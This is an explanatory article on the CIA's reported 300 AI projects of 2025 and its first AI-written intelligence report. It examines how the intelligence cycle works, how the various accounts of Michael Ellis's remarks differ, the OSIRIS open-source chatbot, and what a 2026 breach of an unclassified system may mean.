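# The CIA's roughly 300 AI projects of 2025 and its first AI-written intelligence report

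## How the CIA turns information into reports

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is the main civilian foreign intelligence service of the United States. It collects information about foreign governments and groups, works out what the information means, and passes the results to the president and other senior officials. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had tested about 300 artificial intelligence (AI) projects in the previous year and had recently produced its first AI-generated intelligence report. The CIA has published neither a list of the projects nor the report, but its brochures, job notices and released memos describe its ordinary work and give a fair idea of what "an intelligence report" could be.

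In *AI and Expertise*, an essay on the website of the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin describes intelligence work as delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's meetings or inspect its missiles, so an intelligence service does the sensing and then the "sense-making" on the policymaker's behalf.

### One conversation, from microphone to policymaker

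The CIA turns information into reports through a sequence of steps it calls the intelligence cycle. *Who we are and what we do*, a CIA classroom briefing, lists five: planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Real work is messier, but an invented example illustrates the steps. Suppose US officials want to know whether a certain army is preparing to attack its neighbour, and a hidden microphone picks up two of that army's supply officers talking in Arabic about fuel trucks.

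Getting access to such a room is typically a job for the Directorate of Operations, whose case officers recruit foreigners with access to secrets. The Directorate of Science and Technology builds devices and also collects on its own account, for instance by satellite photography. Had the United States intercepted the same conversation on a telephone line, it would have been a matter for the National Security Agency (NSA), a separate organisation with responsibility for signals intelligence, as ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* sets out. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which gives strategic direction to the country's 18 intelligence organisations.)

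Next, a person or a speech-recognition program transcribes what the two officers said. Small errors at this stage can go uncorrected through the later steps. If an air conditioner drowns out half a word, and the transcript has fifty trucks where the officer said fifteen, a translator who works only from the transcript has no reason to doubt the number, and neither does anyone who handles it later.

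Operations employs its own language officers to translate. In its 2025 job notice for them, the CIA asks for native or near-native fluency in at least one of seven languages, including Arabic and Khmer, and prefers candidates who know the places where people speak it. Local knowledge matters because people leave most things unsaid in private conversation. In a 2024 public account of the directorate, the CIA wrote that communications can be "impossibly difficult to comprehend" without context. For example, "The wedding is on Thursday" may be code or may refer to an actual wedding.

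The conversation is also one of a great many, and the material has to be ranked or filtered so that people read the most relevant part first. Officials call this triage. An agency with few translators has to do it before translating, using clues such as who was speaking and when. With machine translation, software can first make a rough English version of everything, which people then search. An NSA program automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages so that analysts can triage millions of intercepted communications, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. An irrelevant recording ranked near the top wastes a few minutes. If the fuel-truck recording is ranked near the bottom, it may never be read, and nobody would discover the mistake.

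If the recording gets through, Operations turns it into a raw report, which passes on what one source or collection system supplied, with little or no analysis. Collection management officers evaluate what the directorate has collected. According to an older CIA job notice, they must make sure that its reporting is accurate and concise and that it protects sources and methods. In a late-1970s memo released in 2001, *Retention of Classification of Unevaluated Intelligence Reports*, John Blake, then the CIA's deputy director for administration, warned that even a general description of a source could reveal which sectors of a country had CIA agents in them. The reports are "unevaluated" in the sense that Operations vouches for having obtained the information but leaves others to decide whether it is true and what it means.

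Those others work mostly in the Directorate of Analysis. They compare the raw report with everything else they have, which might include satellite images of the base, NSA intercepts, local newspapers and the army's habits in past years. Then they write a finished assessment, an analytic paper that weighs many sources and gives policymakers judgments without recommending a policy. Its main conclusions, called the key judgments, appear at the top. The CIA's recruitment brochure *Directorate of Analysis (DA)* describes the analyst's task as working out what is happening, why, what might happen next and what it means for US interests.

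The CIA can deliver its analysis as a paper, a chart or a spoken briefing. Its most exclusive publication is the President's Daily Brief, a collection of short assessments that the Director of National Intelligence takes to the president each morning. Cabinet members, military commanders and Congress are also customers. A follow-up question from any customer, such as whether the trucks could be for an exercise, starts the cycle again.

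The Directorate of Mission Systems provides the computer systems for this work. In June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency had recently turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into this directorate, which concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). A fifth directorate, Support, handles matters such as hiring, supplies and safety. Officers from the different directorates work together in eleven mission centers, which the CIA's *Organization* page lists by region or threat.

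### What "an intelligence report" can mean

The raw report on the trucks might read: "Two supply officers said on 3 March that fifteen fuel trucks would reach the northern base by the end of the month." The finished assessment might read: "The army is probably preparing for its yearly exercise. An attack this spring is unlikely." The raw report is correct if the officers said that, even if no trucks arrive, but the assessment can be wrong even if every source behind it is accurate.

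In its classroom briefing, the CIA uses "intelligence report" for the product of processing, which could be as simple as a translated document or a description of a satellite photo. Two pages later, it uses "written reports" for the analysts' conclusions, which go to the president. Both are called intelligence reports, so a claim that AI wrote one could refer to either of two very different jobs.

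A raw report of a translated conversation must be faithful to what was said and omit anything that would expose the source. Someone with access to the recording can check it the same afternoon. The writer of a finished assessment must decide which sources matter, reconcile those that conflict, and judge what is likely to happen. Checking the assessment takes someone who knows the army being assessed, and it may be months before events show whether it was right, if they ever do.

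Some documents fall in between. ODNI distinguishes products that rest on a single type of collection from "all-source" products, which draw on every available type. A digest of a week's foreign press rests on one type but still involves a lot of selection. It also matters how much of the work the AI did. People could reasonably call a report "AI-generated" whether a program tidied an analyst's prose or chose the evidence and produced the conclusion.

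### The rules for finished assessments

US intelligence analysis has written rules, its tradecraft standards. They are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which replaced a 2007 version and which ODNI last revised in June 2023. Under the directive, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards. Seven of them bear most directly on whether a paper's conclusions deserve trust, and the fuel trucks can serve as the example again:

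- Describe how good the sources are. The recording is clear, but neither supply officer would necessarily know of a decision to go to war.
- Express uncertainty in set terms. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent. Analysts may also state a level of confidence, such as "high confidence", but never in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers confuse the two.
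- Keep information apart from assumptions and judgments. That the officers mentioned fifteen trucks is information. That they did not know about the microphone is an assumption, and if the conclusion hangs on it, the paper should explain what follows if it is false.
- Consider alternatives. The fuel could be for an exercise, an attack or a bluff. Field hospitals near the border would point towards an attack.
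- Put the main message first and acknowledge contrary evidence. If satellite images show no new trucks at the base, the paper has to mention it.
- Explain any change of view. If last month's paper called an attack unlikely and this month's puts it at even odds, readers need to know what changed.
- Make the most accurate judgment that the evidence allows, including the difficult ones. "We cannot rule out an attack" is safe and nearly useless.

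The other two standards concern relevance to the reader and the use of maps, charts and images.

Directive 203 covers analytic products, so it largely excludes raw reports that contain no analysis. It applies to a finished assessment whether a person or a machine drafted it, since it has no exemption for software. ODNI's separate directive on AI, *Artificial Intelligence*, also refers the question of analytic bias back to Directive 203. But ODNI plainly wrote the standards with human authors in mind. Confidence, for instance, means the analyst's confidence, and readers should receive the message "the analyst intended to send". It is not obvious whose confidence or intention that would be if a machine reached the judgment and a person only approved it.

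People also disagree about whether a given paper meets the standards. In February 2026 the CIA announced that Ratcliffe had ordered 19 finished products retracted or substantively revised for failures of tradecraft and political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds written over the past decade, and an internal review under Ellis had agreed. Joey Stabile argued in *Pulling Reports Playing Politics* that the analysis in one of the 19, on women in white supremacist violence, was strong and that its withdrawal served the administration's political agenda. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, objected that such judgments belong to intelligence professionals (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026)). The CIA released redacted versions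 of three of the 19, which gave outsiders some text to evaluate. They would have much less to go on if the CIA only assured them that an unpublished AI-written paper met the standards.

### Language models, agents and pilots

A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and that developers then train further to follow instructions. It can write, summarise and translate. It can summarise the transcript of the fuel-truck conversation in seconds, but the summary will read just as fluently if it contains a wrong number. Other AI programs, such as those that recognise speech or spot vehicles in satellite images, need not involve a language model, and a count of "AI projects" may well include them.

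An AI agent carries out a multi-step task with little direction. It is usually a language model with access to tools such as a search engine or a database. Without such tools, a model asked whether an army is preparing to attack can draw only on its training and the documents the user supplies. An agent can run a search, read what it finds, search again to fill a gap, and then draft a report. Because the user doesn't see much of how the agent selects its material, a reviewer needs a record of what it searched for and what it passed over, as well as the finished text.

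A pilot is a limited trial of a tool before a decision on wider use. Twenty analysts might try a summarising program for three months while everyone else works as before. A tool in use has been approved and has passed the security checks that approval requires. When the CIA announced faster purchasing rules in February 2026, it referred to "prototypes" and to "operating authority", which is roughly the formal permission to run a system for real work. A tool can work technically in a pilot and never get that permission, so the number of tools an agency has tested is a poor guide to the number its officers rely on.

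### Michael Ellis and the Special Competitive Studies Project

Ellis became deputy director of the CIA on 10 February 2025. According to his CIA biography, he is a lawyer who had been general counsel of the NSA and of the House intelligence committee, and senior director for intelligence programs at the National Security Council. He had also served as an intelligence officer in the Navy Reserve. Just before returning to government, he was general counsel of Rumble, a video-sharing and cloud company. The deputy director helps manage the agency's collection, analysis and covert action, and takes over the director's powers when the director is away, so Ellis is well placed to know what the agency as a whole is doing with AI. But his biography lists no post as a CIA analyst or an engineer, and he presumably got figures such as the 300 projects from his staff.

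Ellis gave the figure in Washington at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit founded in October 2021 by Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. SCSP describes itself as bipartisan and says it makes recommendations to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness as AI advances. SCSP's *AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) describes managers who had banned generative AI or confined it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents, but predicts that future systems will still transform analysis. The summit's page, SCSP's *AI+ Intelligence*, assumes that agencies collect more than human analysts can process and that AI is therefore essential. Ellis's audience probably wanted the CIA to adopt AI faster.

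## What Ellis said about the 300 projects

Ellis spoke at a summit at the Waldorf Astoria hotel in Washington that drew more than 700 people, by SCSP's count. The podcast host Jeanne Meserve moderated the session. SCSP invited readers to watch the day's videos on its YouTube channel, but no transcript of Ellis's remarks seems to be public. The CIA posted the prepared text of a speech that Ratcliffe gave in June, but apparently did not post one for Ellis. The only written accounts of Ellis's remarks therefore seem to be what listeners chose to report.

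Politico published the fullest news story, which survives in a copy on the blog Simple News Channel. The copy looks faithful, since its opening paragraphs match those in OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*. Defense One published a second news report, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Government Executive ran another version of that story under the same title, so the two count as one source. The host, SCSP, published its own summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Joseph Raczynski, a technologist who was in the audience, wrote an enthusiastic account for Legal Tech Monitor.

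### Tested, had or managing

All four witnesses heard a figure of about 300 AI projects. They differ on what the CIA had done with the projects, and when.

| Account | Number | Period | What the CIA did with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, as copied by Simple News Channel | 300 | "last year" | "tested" |
| Defense One | more than 300 | "last year" | "had" |
| SCSP | over 300 | the present | "already managing" |
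| Raczynski, in Legal Tech Monitor | over 300 | "In 2025 alone" | "managed" |

None of the four accounts directly quotes Ellis saying how many projects there were or what the CIA did with them. Politico comes closest by quoting him on their purpose, "to bring new capabilities to our mission", but "tested" is its reporter's word.

The verb matters because it determines which projects are counted. Suppose twenty analysts tried a translation program in March 2025 and the agency dropped it in June, while a program for searching video has been in daily use since 2023 and nobody has had reason to test it again. A count of projects that the CIA tested in 2025 would include only the translation program, a count of those it was managing in April 2026 would include only the video program, and a count of those it had in 2025 would include both. If Ellis meant trials, most of the 300 could have ended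 by the time he spoke, and officers might rely on only a handful of them. If he meant projects under way in spring 2026, the CIA was running a large and varied collection of AI systems.

Politico's version is the most detailed, since it gives a purpose and examples for the projects. SCSP's present tense comes from a short summary of a whole day, written by an organisation that wants agencies to adopt AI faster. Raczynski's text puts the projects in 2025, but a table further down lists "300+ Active Initiatives" under 2025–2026. The same table describes a doubling of the CIA's reporting on foreign technology as a "200% Increase", when a doubling is an increase of 100 per cent, so the table is a poor guide to exact wording. "Tested" is probably the closest to what Ellis said, but Defense One's "had" is the safest wording because it implies the least.

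Ellis spoke in April 2026, so "last year" most naturally means calendar year 2025, and Raczynski took it that way. Ellis could also have meant the government's fiscal year, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, or more loosely the past twelve months. The difference matters little for the count, but it affects whether the AI-written intelligence report was one of the 300 projects. SCSP included it among them. Government Executive dated the projects to "last year" and the report to "recently", so the report could date from 2026 and belong to a later project.

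### What the projects were for

The record contains two broad examples of what the projects did: processing large datasets and translating languages. The first could describe a program that searches a million travel records for one name, or one that groups thousands of news articles by subject.

The CIA was also already doing these things by July 2025, when Ellis told The Washington Times (2025) that AI was helping analysts digest large volumes of information, speeding up translation and helping operations officers plan their activities. He said that the agency had its own AI and was "bringing models onto the high side", meaning onto its classified networks. He added that officers who didn't use these models in their daily work were "not going to be successful at CIA". So at least some AI for these jobs was past the trial stage by mid-2025. Some of the 300 projects may have been improvements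 to tools that officers already used, or attempts to use those tools on new material, but an outsider can't tell how many were new ideas.

Ellis also spoke in April of getting AI and other new technology to officers who collect secrets abroad. He expected much of the effort to come from the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which runs the CIA's hacking operations and had recently been raised to a mission center. He said the change was already letting the CIA "deploy new tools to the field", according to Defense One. Neither news report makes clear whether such tools were AI projects or were counted among the roughly 300.

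The accounts conflict more seriously over triage. Raczynski wrote that automated agents "are now scanning massive data streams" and flagging odd patterns for analysts. Defense One described triage and flagging trends as jobs for future AI tools. Politico likewise listed spotting trends among the tasks of an assistant that the CIA had not yet built into its analytic software.

The two professional reporters' accounts are more reliable here than that of Raczynski, an admiring listener. His wording is also odd, as he wrote that the agents look for patterns that are "confidently wrong". People normally use that phrase for a chatbot that states a falsehood with assurance, and it makes little sense as a description of something in a data stream. Perhaps Ellis warned about such errors and Raczynski joined two separate remarks. The CIA may well have had other triage software running in April 2026,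 but his article is weak evidence for it.

### AI co-workers, then teams of agents

Ellis made two forecasts. The nearer one is that the CIA will build "AI co-workers" into all of its analytic platforms, the classified software in which analysts search for material and write. He described the co-worker as "a kind of classified version of generative AI" that would help with basic tasks. He expected it "within the next couple of years", which from April 2026 means around spring 2028, though "a couple" is imprecise. Later accounts made the date firmer. Raczynski wrote "within two years", as did Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

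According to the two news reports, the co-worker's tasks are to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, test conclusions, compare drafts with the tradecraft standards and spot trends in what the CIA collects. These tasks range widely, from editing for clarity, which word processors already do in a small way, to helping draft key judgments, which are a paper's conclusions. Comparing a draft with the standards could mean a mechanical check that "likely" never appears in the same sentence as "high confidence", or a check that the paper considers the right alternative explanations, which takes knowledge of the subject.

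Ellis promised that the co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is easy to believe if the program tidies the sentence "An attack this spring is unlikely" after an analyst has reached that view, but harder if it reads the evidence on the fuel trucks and proposes the sentence for the analyst to keep or reject. Both count as helping to draft a key judgment, and none of the accounts makes clear which one Ellis meant.

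Ellis said that over the next ten years the CIA would come to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", and that officers would manage teams of AI agents so the agency could do more intelligence work, faster. According to SCSP, the purpose is to free officers from routine sifting so that they can spend their time on critical thinking, mentorship and difficult judgments. An officer investigating the fuel trucks might have one agent search satellite images, another read the local press and a third look for contrary evidence, and would step in when their findings disagreed.

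According to Politico, Ellis added that the agency would make sure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". Ratcliffe said something similar in his June speech to the Amazon summit, that "only people can decide which path to follow". Neither man defined a key decision. Approving the final text of an assessment surely counts as one. Most people probably wouldn't include choosing which forty of four thousand intercepts to read, though that choice can determine what the assessment concludes. Raczynski described the change as a shift from a human "in the loop", who approves each step, to a human "on the loop", who watches the system work and intervenes when something looks wrong. If he understood Ellis correctly, the agency could keep its promise about key decisions while machines made a very large number of the smaller ones.

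The forecasts also depend on AI getting better at particular things. A few months earlier, two strategists in what was then the CIA's digital directorate and a retired colleague had published ideas for AI in intelligence in *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025). They wrote that their concepts relied heavily on "substantial advances" in AI's ability to analyse and combine varied datasets. They acknowledged limitations at the time but argued for starting research and development anyway. As far as the accounts show, Ellis attached no such condition to his dates.

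At a cybersecurity conference in Washington in September 2026, Ellis said the CIA was already giving officers advanced AI models and expected to find more uses for them as it paired them with real-world data, MeriTalk reported. That fits his nearer forecast, but giving officers access to a model is a smaller achievement than building an assistant into every analytic platform.

### China and the White House

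Ellis gave two reasons for the hurry. One was China, which he called the country's top adversary. He said China had been "nowhere near America" in technological innovation "five to ten years ago", but that this was no longer true. According to Raczynski, Ellis also said that China aimed to overtake the United States as the dominant AI power by 2030, was "distilling" American models (training its own on their outputs), and wanted the world to run on Chinese-designed technology.

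He had been making this case since he took the job. In May 2025, he called China "the existential threat to American security" and said the CIA's top priority included helping American companies keep a decisive lead in areas such as AI, chips and biotechnology (Axios, *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says*, 2025). Two months later he told The Washington Times that the two countries were in a race to "build, protect [and] govern AI faster".

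The other reason Ellis gave for the CIA's adoption of AI was that the White House was pressing federal agencies to take up the technology quickly. When President Trump announced an AI Action Plan in July 2025, Ellis said it would set up both the government and the private sector to win the AI race. His April warning that no single supplier should be able to limit the CIA's use of AI was part of the same argument.

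The CIA was under instructions to adopt AI quickly, so it had a reason to announce a large number of projects. That doesn't make the number false, but it makes it likely that Ellis's staff leaned towards counting small experiments as "AI projects". The rivalry with China explains why the CIA wants AI to work, but the accounts of the speech include nothing about whether the projects worked.

Ellis gave other figures in the same speech that are easy to confuse with the 300. He said the CIA had doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology, and by Raczynski's account it had also tripled its open-source reporting on emerging technology. Those figures measure reporting about technology abroad, such as semiconductors and cloud computing, all of which people could have written without AI.

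### The 137 pilots of 2017

The CIA had given an earlier count in September 2017, when Dawn Meyerriecks, then its deputy director for science and technology, said on a panel at a Washington conference that the agency had 137 pilot projects involving AI. Her title resembled Ellis's, but she headed one directorate, whereas he is second in command of the whole agency. The trade publications Nextgov (in *What the CIA’s Tech Director Wants from AI*) and Defense Daily covered the panel.

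Meyerriecks gave more detail about the projects than Ellis later would. Some automatically tagged objects in video so that analysts could go straight to the relevant parts. Others tried to predict events from patterns in large amounts of data. She said that for a North Korean launch, for example, the CIA wanted to find things that tended to happen beforehand and then work out which were causally connected to the launch. It could do that "in pockets", she said. She also mentioned that about 100 people from around the agency had given up their lunch hours to attend the first meeting of an internal AI group.

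Meyerriecks worried mainly about explaining the results. The evidence in the President's Daily Brief has to support the conclusions, and she said that officials could not take the president a recommendation from a process nobody understood. Suppose that a program had learned from past years to predict an army's exercises, and that it now gave a 90 per cent chance of an attack instead. The president would want to know why, and "the pattern resembles earlier attacks" would not be enough to act on. Analysts would also not know what further intelligence to collect to become more certain. Defense Daily reported that the CIA was not ready to use AI to help with decisions until it better understood why the technology produced its outputs. Meyerriecks was confident that developers would solve the problem, because medicine and law also needed explainable results.

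Nine years later, Ellis was proposing to have AI help draft key judgments, which are among the conclusions that concerned Meyerriecks. He doesn't claim in any of the accounts that the models can now explain their conclusions. His answer to the worry, so far as he gave one, was to keep people in charge of key decisions. That gives the president someone to question, but it helps with Meyerriecks's problem only if that person can reconstruct the reasons from the evidence without relying on the program's account of them.

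The 2017 coverage is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact wording of the 2026 reports. Nextgov quoted Meyerriecks as warning against a recommendation based on "a process that no one understands". Defense Daily quoted what must be the same remark as "something that nobody understands what happened in the middle". Since two reporters covering the same panel differed even in direct quotations, it is not surprising that four listeners in 2026 reported different verbs.

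### Why 137 and 300 do not make a trend

The figures of 137 and 300 projects don't give a reliable growth rate, because the two officials counted over different periods. If the counts were comparable, they would imply growth of about 10 per cent a year over eight years, which would be remarkably slow for a period in which large language models came into general use.

Meyerriecks gave the number of pilots in progress at one moment. If Politico's wording is right, Ellis gave the number tested over a whole year, which would be larger even if activity had not grown. For example, if the CIA always had 137 pilots running, each lasting ten months and replaced when it ended, it would start about 164 in a year. Including the 137 already running on 1 January, it would test about 301. If each pilot lasted six months, the yearly total would be 411, and a figure of 300 would imply that activity had shrunk.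 If SCSP's wording, "already managing", is right, both figures describe a single moment and the comparison is fairer, but SCSP's is one of the less reliable versions.

What counts as a project has probably changed as well. Meyerriecks counted "pilot projects" and Ellis counted "projects", which might include tools in regular use. In 2017, tagging video and translating Arabic would have required separate programs, which were presumably counted as separate pilots. A modern language model can translate, summarise and search, so one project might now cover what once took several. But this versatility could also raise the count, because if fifteen offices each try the same chatbot on their own files, the CIA could count fifteen projects instead of one. The CIA has published no counting rule for either year.

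Even a well-defined count would leave out most of what an outsider would want to know about the projects, such as their size. A two-week trial of a summarising program by four analysts would count as one project, and so would a translation system developed over several years for the whole Directorate of Operations. The accounts of the speech give neither a budget for the 300 projects nor the number of people who took part.

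They also don't show how many of the projects succeeded. The count would be 300 whether 30 of them became tools that officers use every day or none lasted beyond its trial. With 30 such tools, 2025 may have been a very good year. Ratcliffe said in June that the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct", and an agency that does so should expect many of its trials to fail. The number of tools approved to run on classified networks, and the number of officers who use them in a normal week, would be much more informative.

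Ratcliffe gave no new count of AI projects in his June speech. He announced that the CIA had completed nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, but he was talking about technology purchases in general. One purchase can serve several AI projects or none, and a project that the CIA builds itself may need no purchase. MeriTalk's report of Ellis's September remarks doesn't give a new count either.

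## Known CIA tools for sifting and translating information

No public source links any named CIA tool to the roughly 300 AI projects Ellis cited. SCSP's summary of the summit mentions both the projects and OSIRIS, a CIA tool for making sense of public material, but in its accounts of different panels. The tools officials have described are still the closest available evidence of what the projects may include, because they process large datasets and translate, which are the tasks Ellis gave as examples.

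The known tools are a lopsided sample, because officials can discuss a program that processes foreign newspapers without revealing secrets, which is harder with one that processes stolen documents. Most of the detail dates from 2023 and 2024, before the year Ellis's count covers. It is good evidence of what the CIA was doing by then, but not of how well its tools work now, because language models have improved greatly since then.

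### OSIRIS

OSIRIS is a generative AI tool for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public or commercially available material. It belongs to the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. Randy Nixon, then the office's director, traced its history on a 2023 podcast by Janes, a defence intelligence company, to a service that was translating foreign newspapers and monitoring radio in 1941. In September 2023 Nixon told Bloomberg that the CIA was building a ChatGPT-style chatbot for all the US intelligence agencies, according to Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT*. He almost certainly meant OSIRIS, which has the same owner and functions. OSIRIS reached "initial operational capability" in 2023, according to John Pulju's *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence* (2024), published in the CIA's own journal. The phrase usually means that the first users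 have a basic version good enough for real work, so OSIRIS was past the pilot stage more than two years before Ellis spoke.

OSIRIS takes in only unclassified material, such as news articles or data the government has bought. Other AI programs have already handled at least some of it. In her 2024 essay *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Jennifer Ewbank, who had run the CIA's digital directorate until early that year, called the material "itself the result of AI-powered workflows". A language model then combines it into summaries with notes on the sources. ExecutiveGov (2023) reported after Nixon's announcement that analysts can see the original source. They can also ask follow-up questions in a chat, and Nixon promised that the answers would be "also sourced".

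An analyst might, for instance, check whether the local press supports the conversation about the fuel trucks. OSIRIS could summarise forty articles from the northern province and report that three petrol stations there have run dry, citing a local newspaper. The analyst could then ask whether the same thing happened before last year's exercise. If OSIRIS cites an article from last March showing that it did, the shortage looks more like routine than preparation for war.

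Chatbots that cite sources usually search a collection of documents first and pass the best matches to the language model, which writes its answer from them. The CIA hasn't said whether OSIRIS works this way. If it does, its answer won't use or mention any article that the search misses.

The sourcing matters because language models make things up. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend" and said analysts must be able to tell "with absolute certainty" where information comes from, according to Frank Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*. A citation makes an invented fact easy to catch, since the reader can open the article and look for the petrol stations. It helps less if the article is in Khmer and the reader doesn't know Khmer, because the reader would be checking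 the summary against a machine translation that may contain the same mistake. A citation also wouldn't reveal that the summary left out another article, in which the owner of the petrol stations blames a broken pipeline.

Thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using OSIRIS by May 2024, Bajak reported. No later figure seems to be public, and "thousands" could include people who tried it once. OSIRIS ran on models from several companies, which Mulchandani would not name. The CIA was trying out all the major models, partly because the best model kept changing, so OSIRIS may well run on different ones today. It was apparently still in use in April 2026, when SCSP described analysts using it to curate datasets and find gaps in public disclosures.

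Its place in the CIA has probably changed too. The old digital directorate was responsible for open-source intelligence, but Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that its successor, the Directorate of Mission Systems, was not. He didn't say which part of the agency had taken over the work.

Ewbank stressed that OSIRIS "does not produce analytic products". She said it helps specialists make sense of a mass of material, and that the chatbot is also useful for questioning assumptions or exploring alternative scenarios. But whether a summary counts as a product depends on how people use it. At the roundtable that Pulju described, Nixon mentioned that the Open Source Enterprise writes its own analytic products from public material, and a summary with sources is close to a first draft of one. At the same event Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at a Washington think tank, proposed using tools like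 OSIRIS more widely, including to identify bias in sources, though the CIA has not said that OSIRIS can identify bias.

It's hard for outsiders to tell how well OSIRIS works. It won the first innovation award from the OSINT Foundation, a professional association for open-source specialists, according to Intelligence Community News' *OSINT Foundation announces 2024 Awards honorees*. The award is for something that has "demonstrably improved" open-source work, but the award citation contains no measurements. The CIA doesn't seem to have published an error rate or an estimate of the time saved.

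OSIRIS would count as one of the CIA's AI projects in 2025, but it would count as a trial that year only if the agency was testing something new in it, such as a replacement model.

### The breach of an open-source system in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 The New York Times reported that the CIA and ODNI had discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open-source intelligence. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) confirmed the report, citing a source who said there had been a disruption but the exposure was limited and did not involve classified networks.

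None of the coverage names the hacked system. According to Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026), the Times described it as a computer network for extracting insights from public, unclassified material. OSIRIS fits that description, but other systems might too. Nixon told Janes that his office ran the open-source technology for the whole intelligence community, including the shared data store and the means of delivering the data. An attack on any of these could have led to the same headlines, so the coverage doesn't establish that hackers broke into OSIRIS.

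It is also unclear what the attack disrupted, including whether analysts lost access to the system and for how long. A CIA official mentioned only "a disruption to an unclassified network" that the agency had resolved, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026), which took the statement from the Washington Examiner. An ODNI official denied any disruption to critical capabilities. David DiMolfetta's *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (2026), written for Nextgov, cites one source who confirmed the breach and a second who said the disruption was over. On the day of the news, it was not known who the intruders were or what information they had obtained, according to Backus and Miller's *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (2026).

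Much of the material in such a system is public, so an adversary would most like to see how analysts use it. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that their searches would reveal American intelligence priorities and blind spots. Questions to a chatbot could reveal even more than search terms, because people write them out in full. If the army saw the question "Did petrol stations near the northern base run dry before last year's exercise?", it would learn that somebody suspects a fuel delivery, and it might start looking for microphones.

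Nixon raised a similar worry in 2023, when he complained to Janes about colleagues who look things up on Google, where "everybody saw what you did". ExecutiveGov noted that the CIA did not disclose that year how its new chatbot would keep information from spreading to the open internet. It is not public whether the intruders of 2026 saw any searches.

### Translation and transcription

Nixon also gave the most informative public account of machine translation at the CIA. He told Janes that it "works great on some languages" and only "okay" on others, and that his staff had to know the difference. For a difficult language, the machine would write a first draft, and the office's language experts were learning to check it, because a single wrong word can change the meaning. By 2023, this work was routine. Linda Weissgold, who retired as the CIA's head of analysis that year, also told Bajak that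 the agency had used AI for translation during her tenure. She distinguished these older programs from generative AI.

Checking limits how much time the software saves. If a linguist needs an hour to translate an article and twenty minutes to check a machine's draft, the linguist can finish three times as many articles. But the machine can draft thousands of translations in the same hour, so most must go to readers unchecked or wait until somebody decides they are worth checking. Ellis told The Washington Times in July 2025 that AI was speeding up translation, but he gave no figure. He could have meant that linguists got drafts to correct more quickly, or that analysts read uncorrected translations, and the second would be a much bigger change.

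Less is public about transcription. Ewbank listed it in 2024 among the CIA's uses of AI, along with translation and triage, and wrote that OSIRIS was the most vivid example of these uses. She named no languages and gave no accuracy figure. The obvious use is foreign broadcasts, since Nixon said the Open Source Enterprise takes in thousands of hours of video. One program could turn a newscast into text and another could translate it, so that an analyst could search a week of television for a general's name.

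A program that does well on a newsreader speaking clearly into a good microphone could do badly on the two supply officers, who were talking over an air conditioner, probably interrupting each other and perhaps speaking in dialect. The CIA's experience with open-source material is therefore only weak evidence of how well such programs work on its covert recordings. Researchers have measured the accuracy of comparable software outside the CIA.

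### Sifting

Well before language models came into general use, the CIA had software that helped decide what analysts should read first. Weissgold described to Bajak a program that alerted analysts outside working hours to potentially important developments. The details were classified, so the program couldn't send them, but it could send a message to come in and look. Such a program only has to recognise that a report matters to a particular analyst, not summarise or explain it.

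By 2024 CIA officials were describing triage as one of the main uses of AI. In March of that year, Juliane Gallina, who then ran the digital directorate, and Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, discussed the agency's use of AI on its podcast (CIA's *Spies Supercharged* (2024)). According to CIA's *Creating the Future of Intelligence with DDI*, Gallina argues that no team of people could get through all the incoming news articles and intelligence reports, but that people working with AI can at least keep up better.

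On the same web page, the CIA makes its boldest claim about speed, that material that once took "weeks or even months to triage" now takes "a fraction of the time". But the claim is part of an imagined story about an officer in an authoritarian country, so it is an illustration and not a measurement, and the CIA doesn't specify the fraction. Speed alone would also be a poor measure of success, because a program could sort reports quickly and still discard important ones.

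The one numerical result Bajak reports comes from a different agency. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency ran Sable Spear, an operation against Chinese trafficking in the opioid fentanyl. A contractor, Rhombus Power, used AI on unclassified data and found twice as many companies, and 400 per cent more people, "engaged in illegal or suspicious commerce" than analysts had found unaided. Officials considered the results good enough to share with Beijing. But "suspicious" commerce may be innocent, and without knowing how many of the additional people turned out to be traffickers, one can't tell how many were false alarms.

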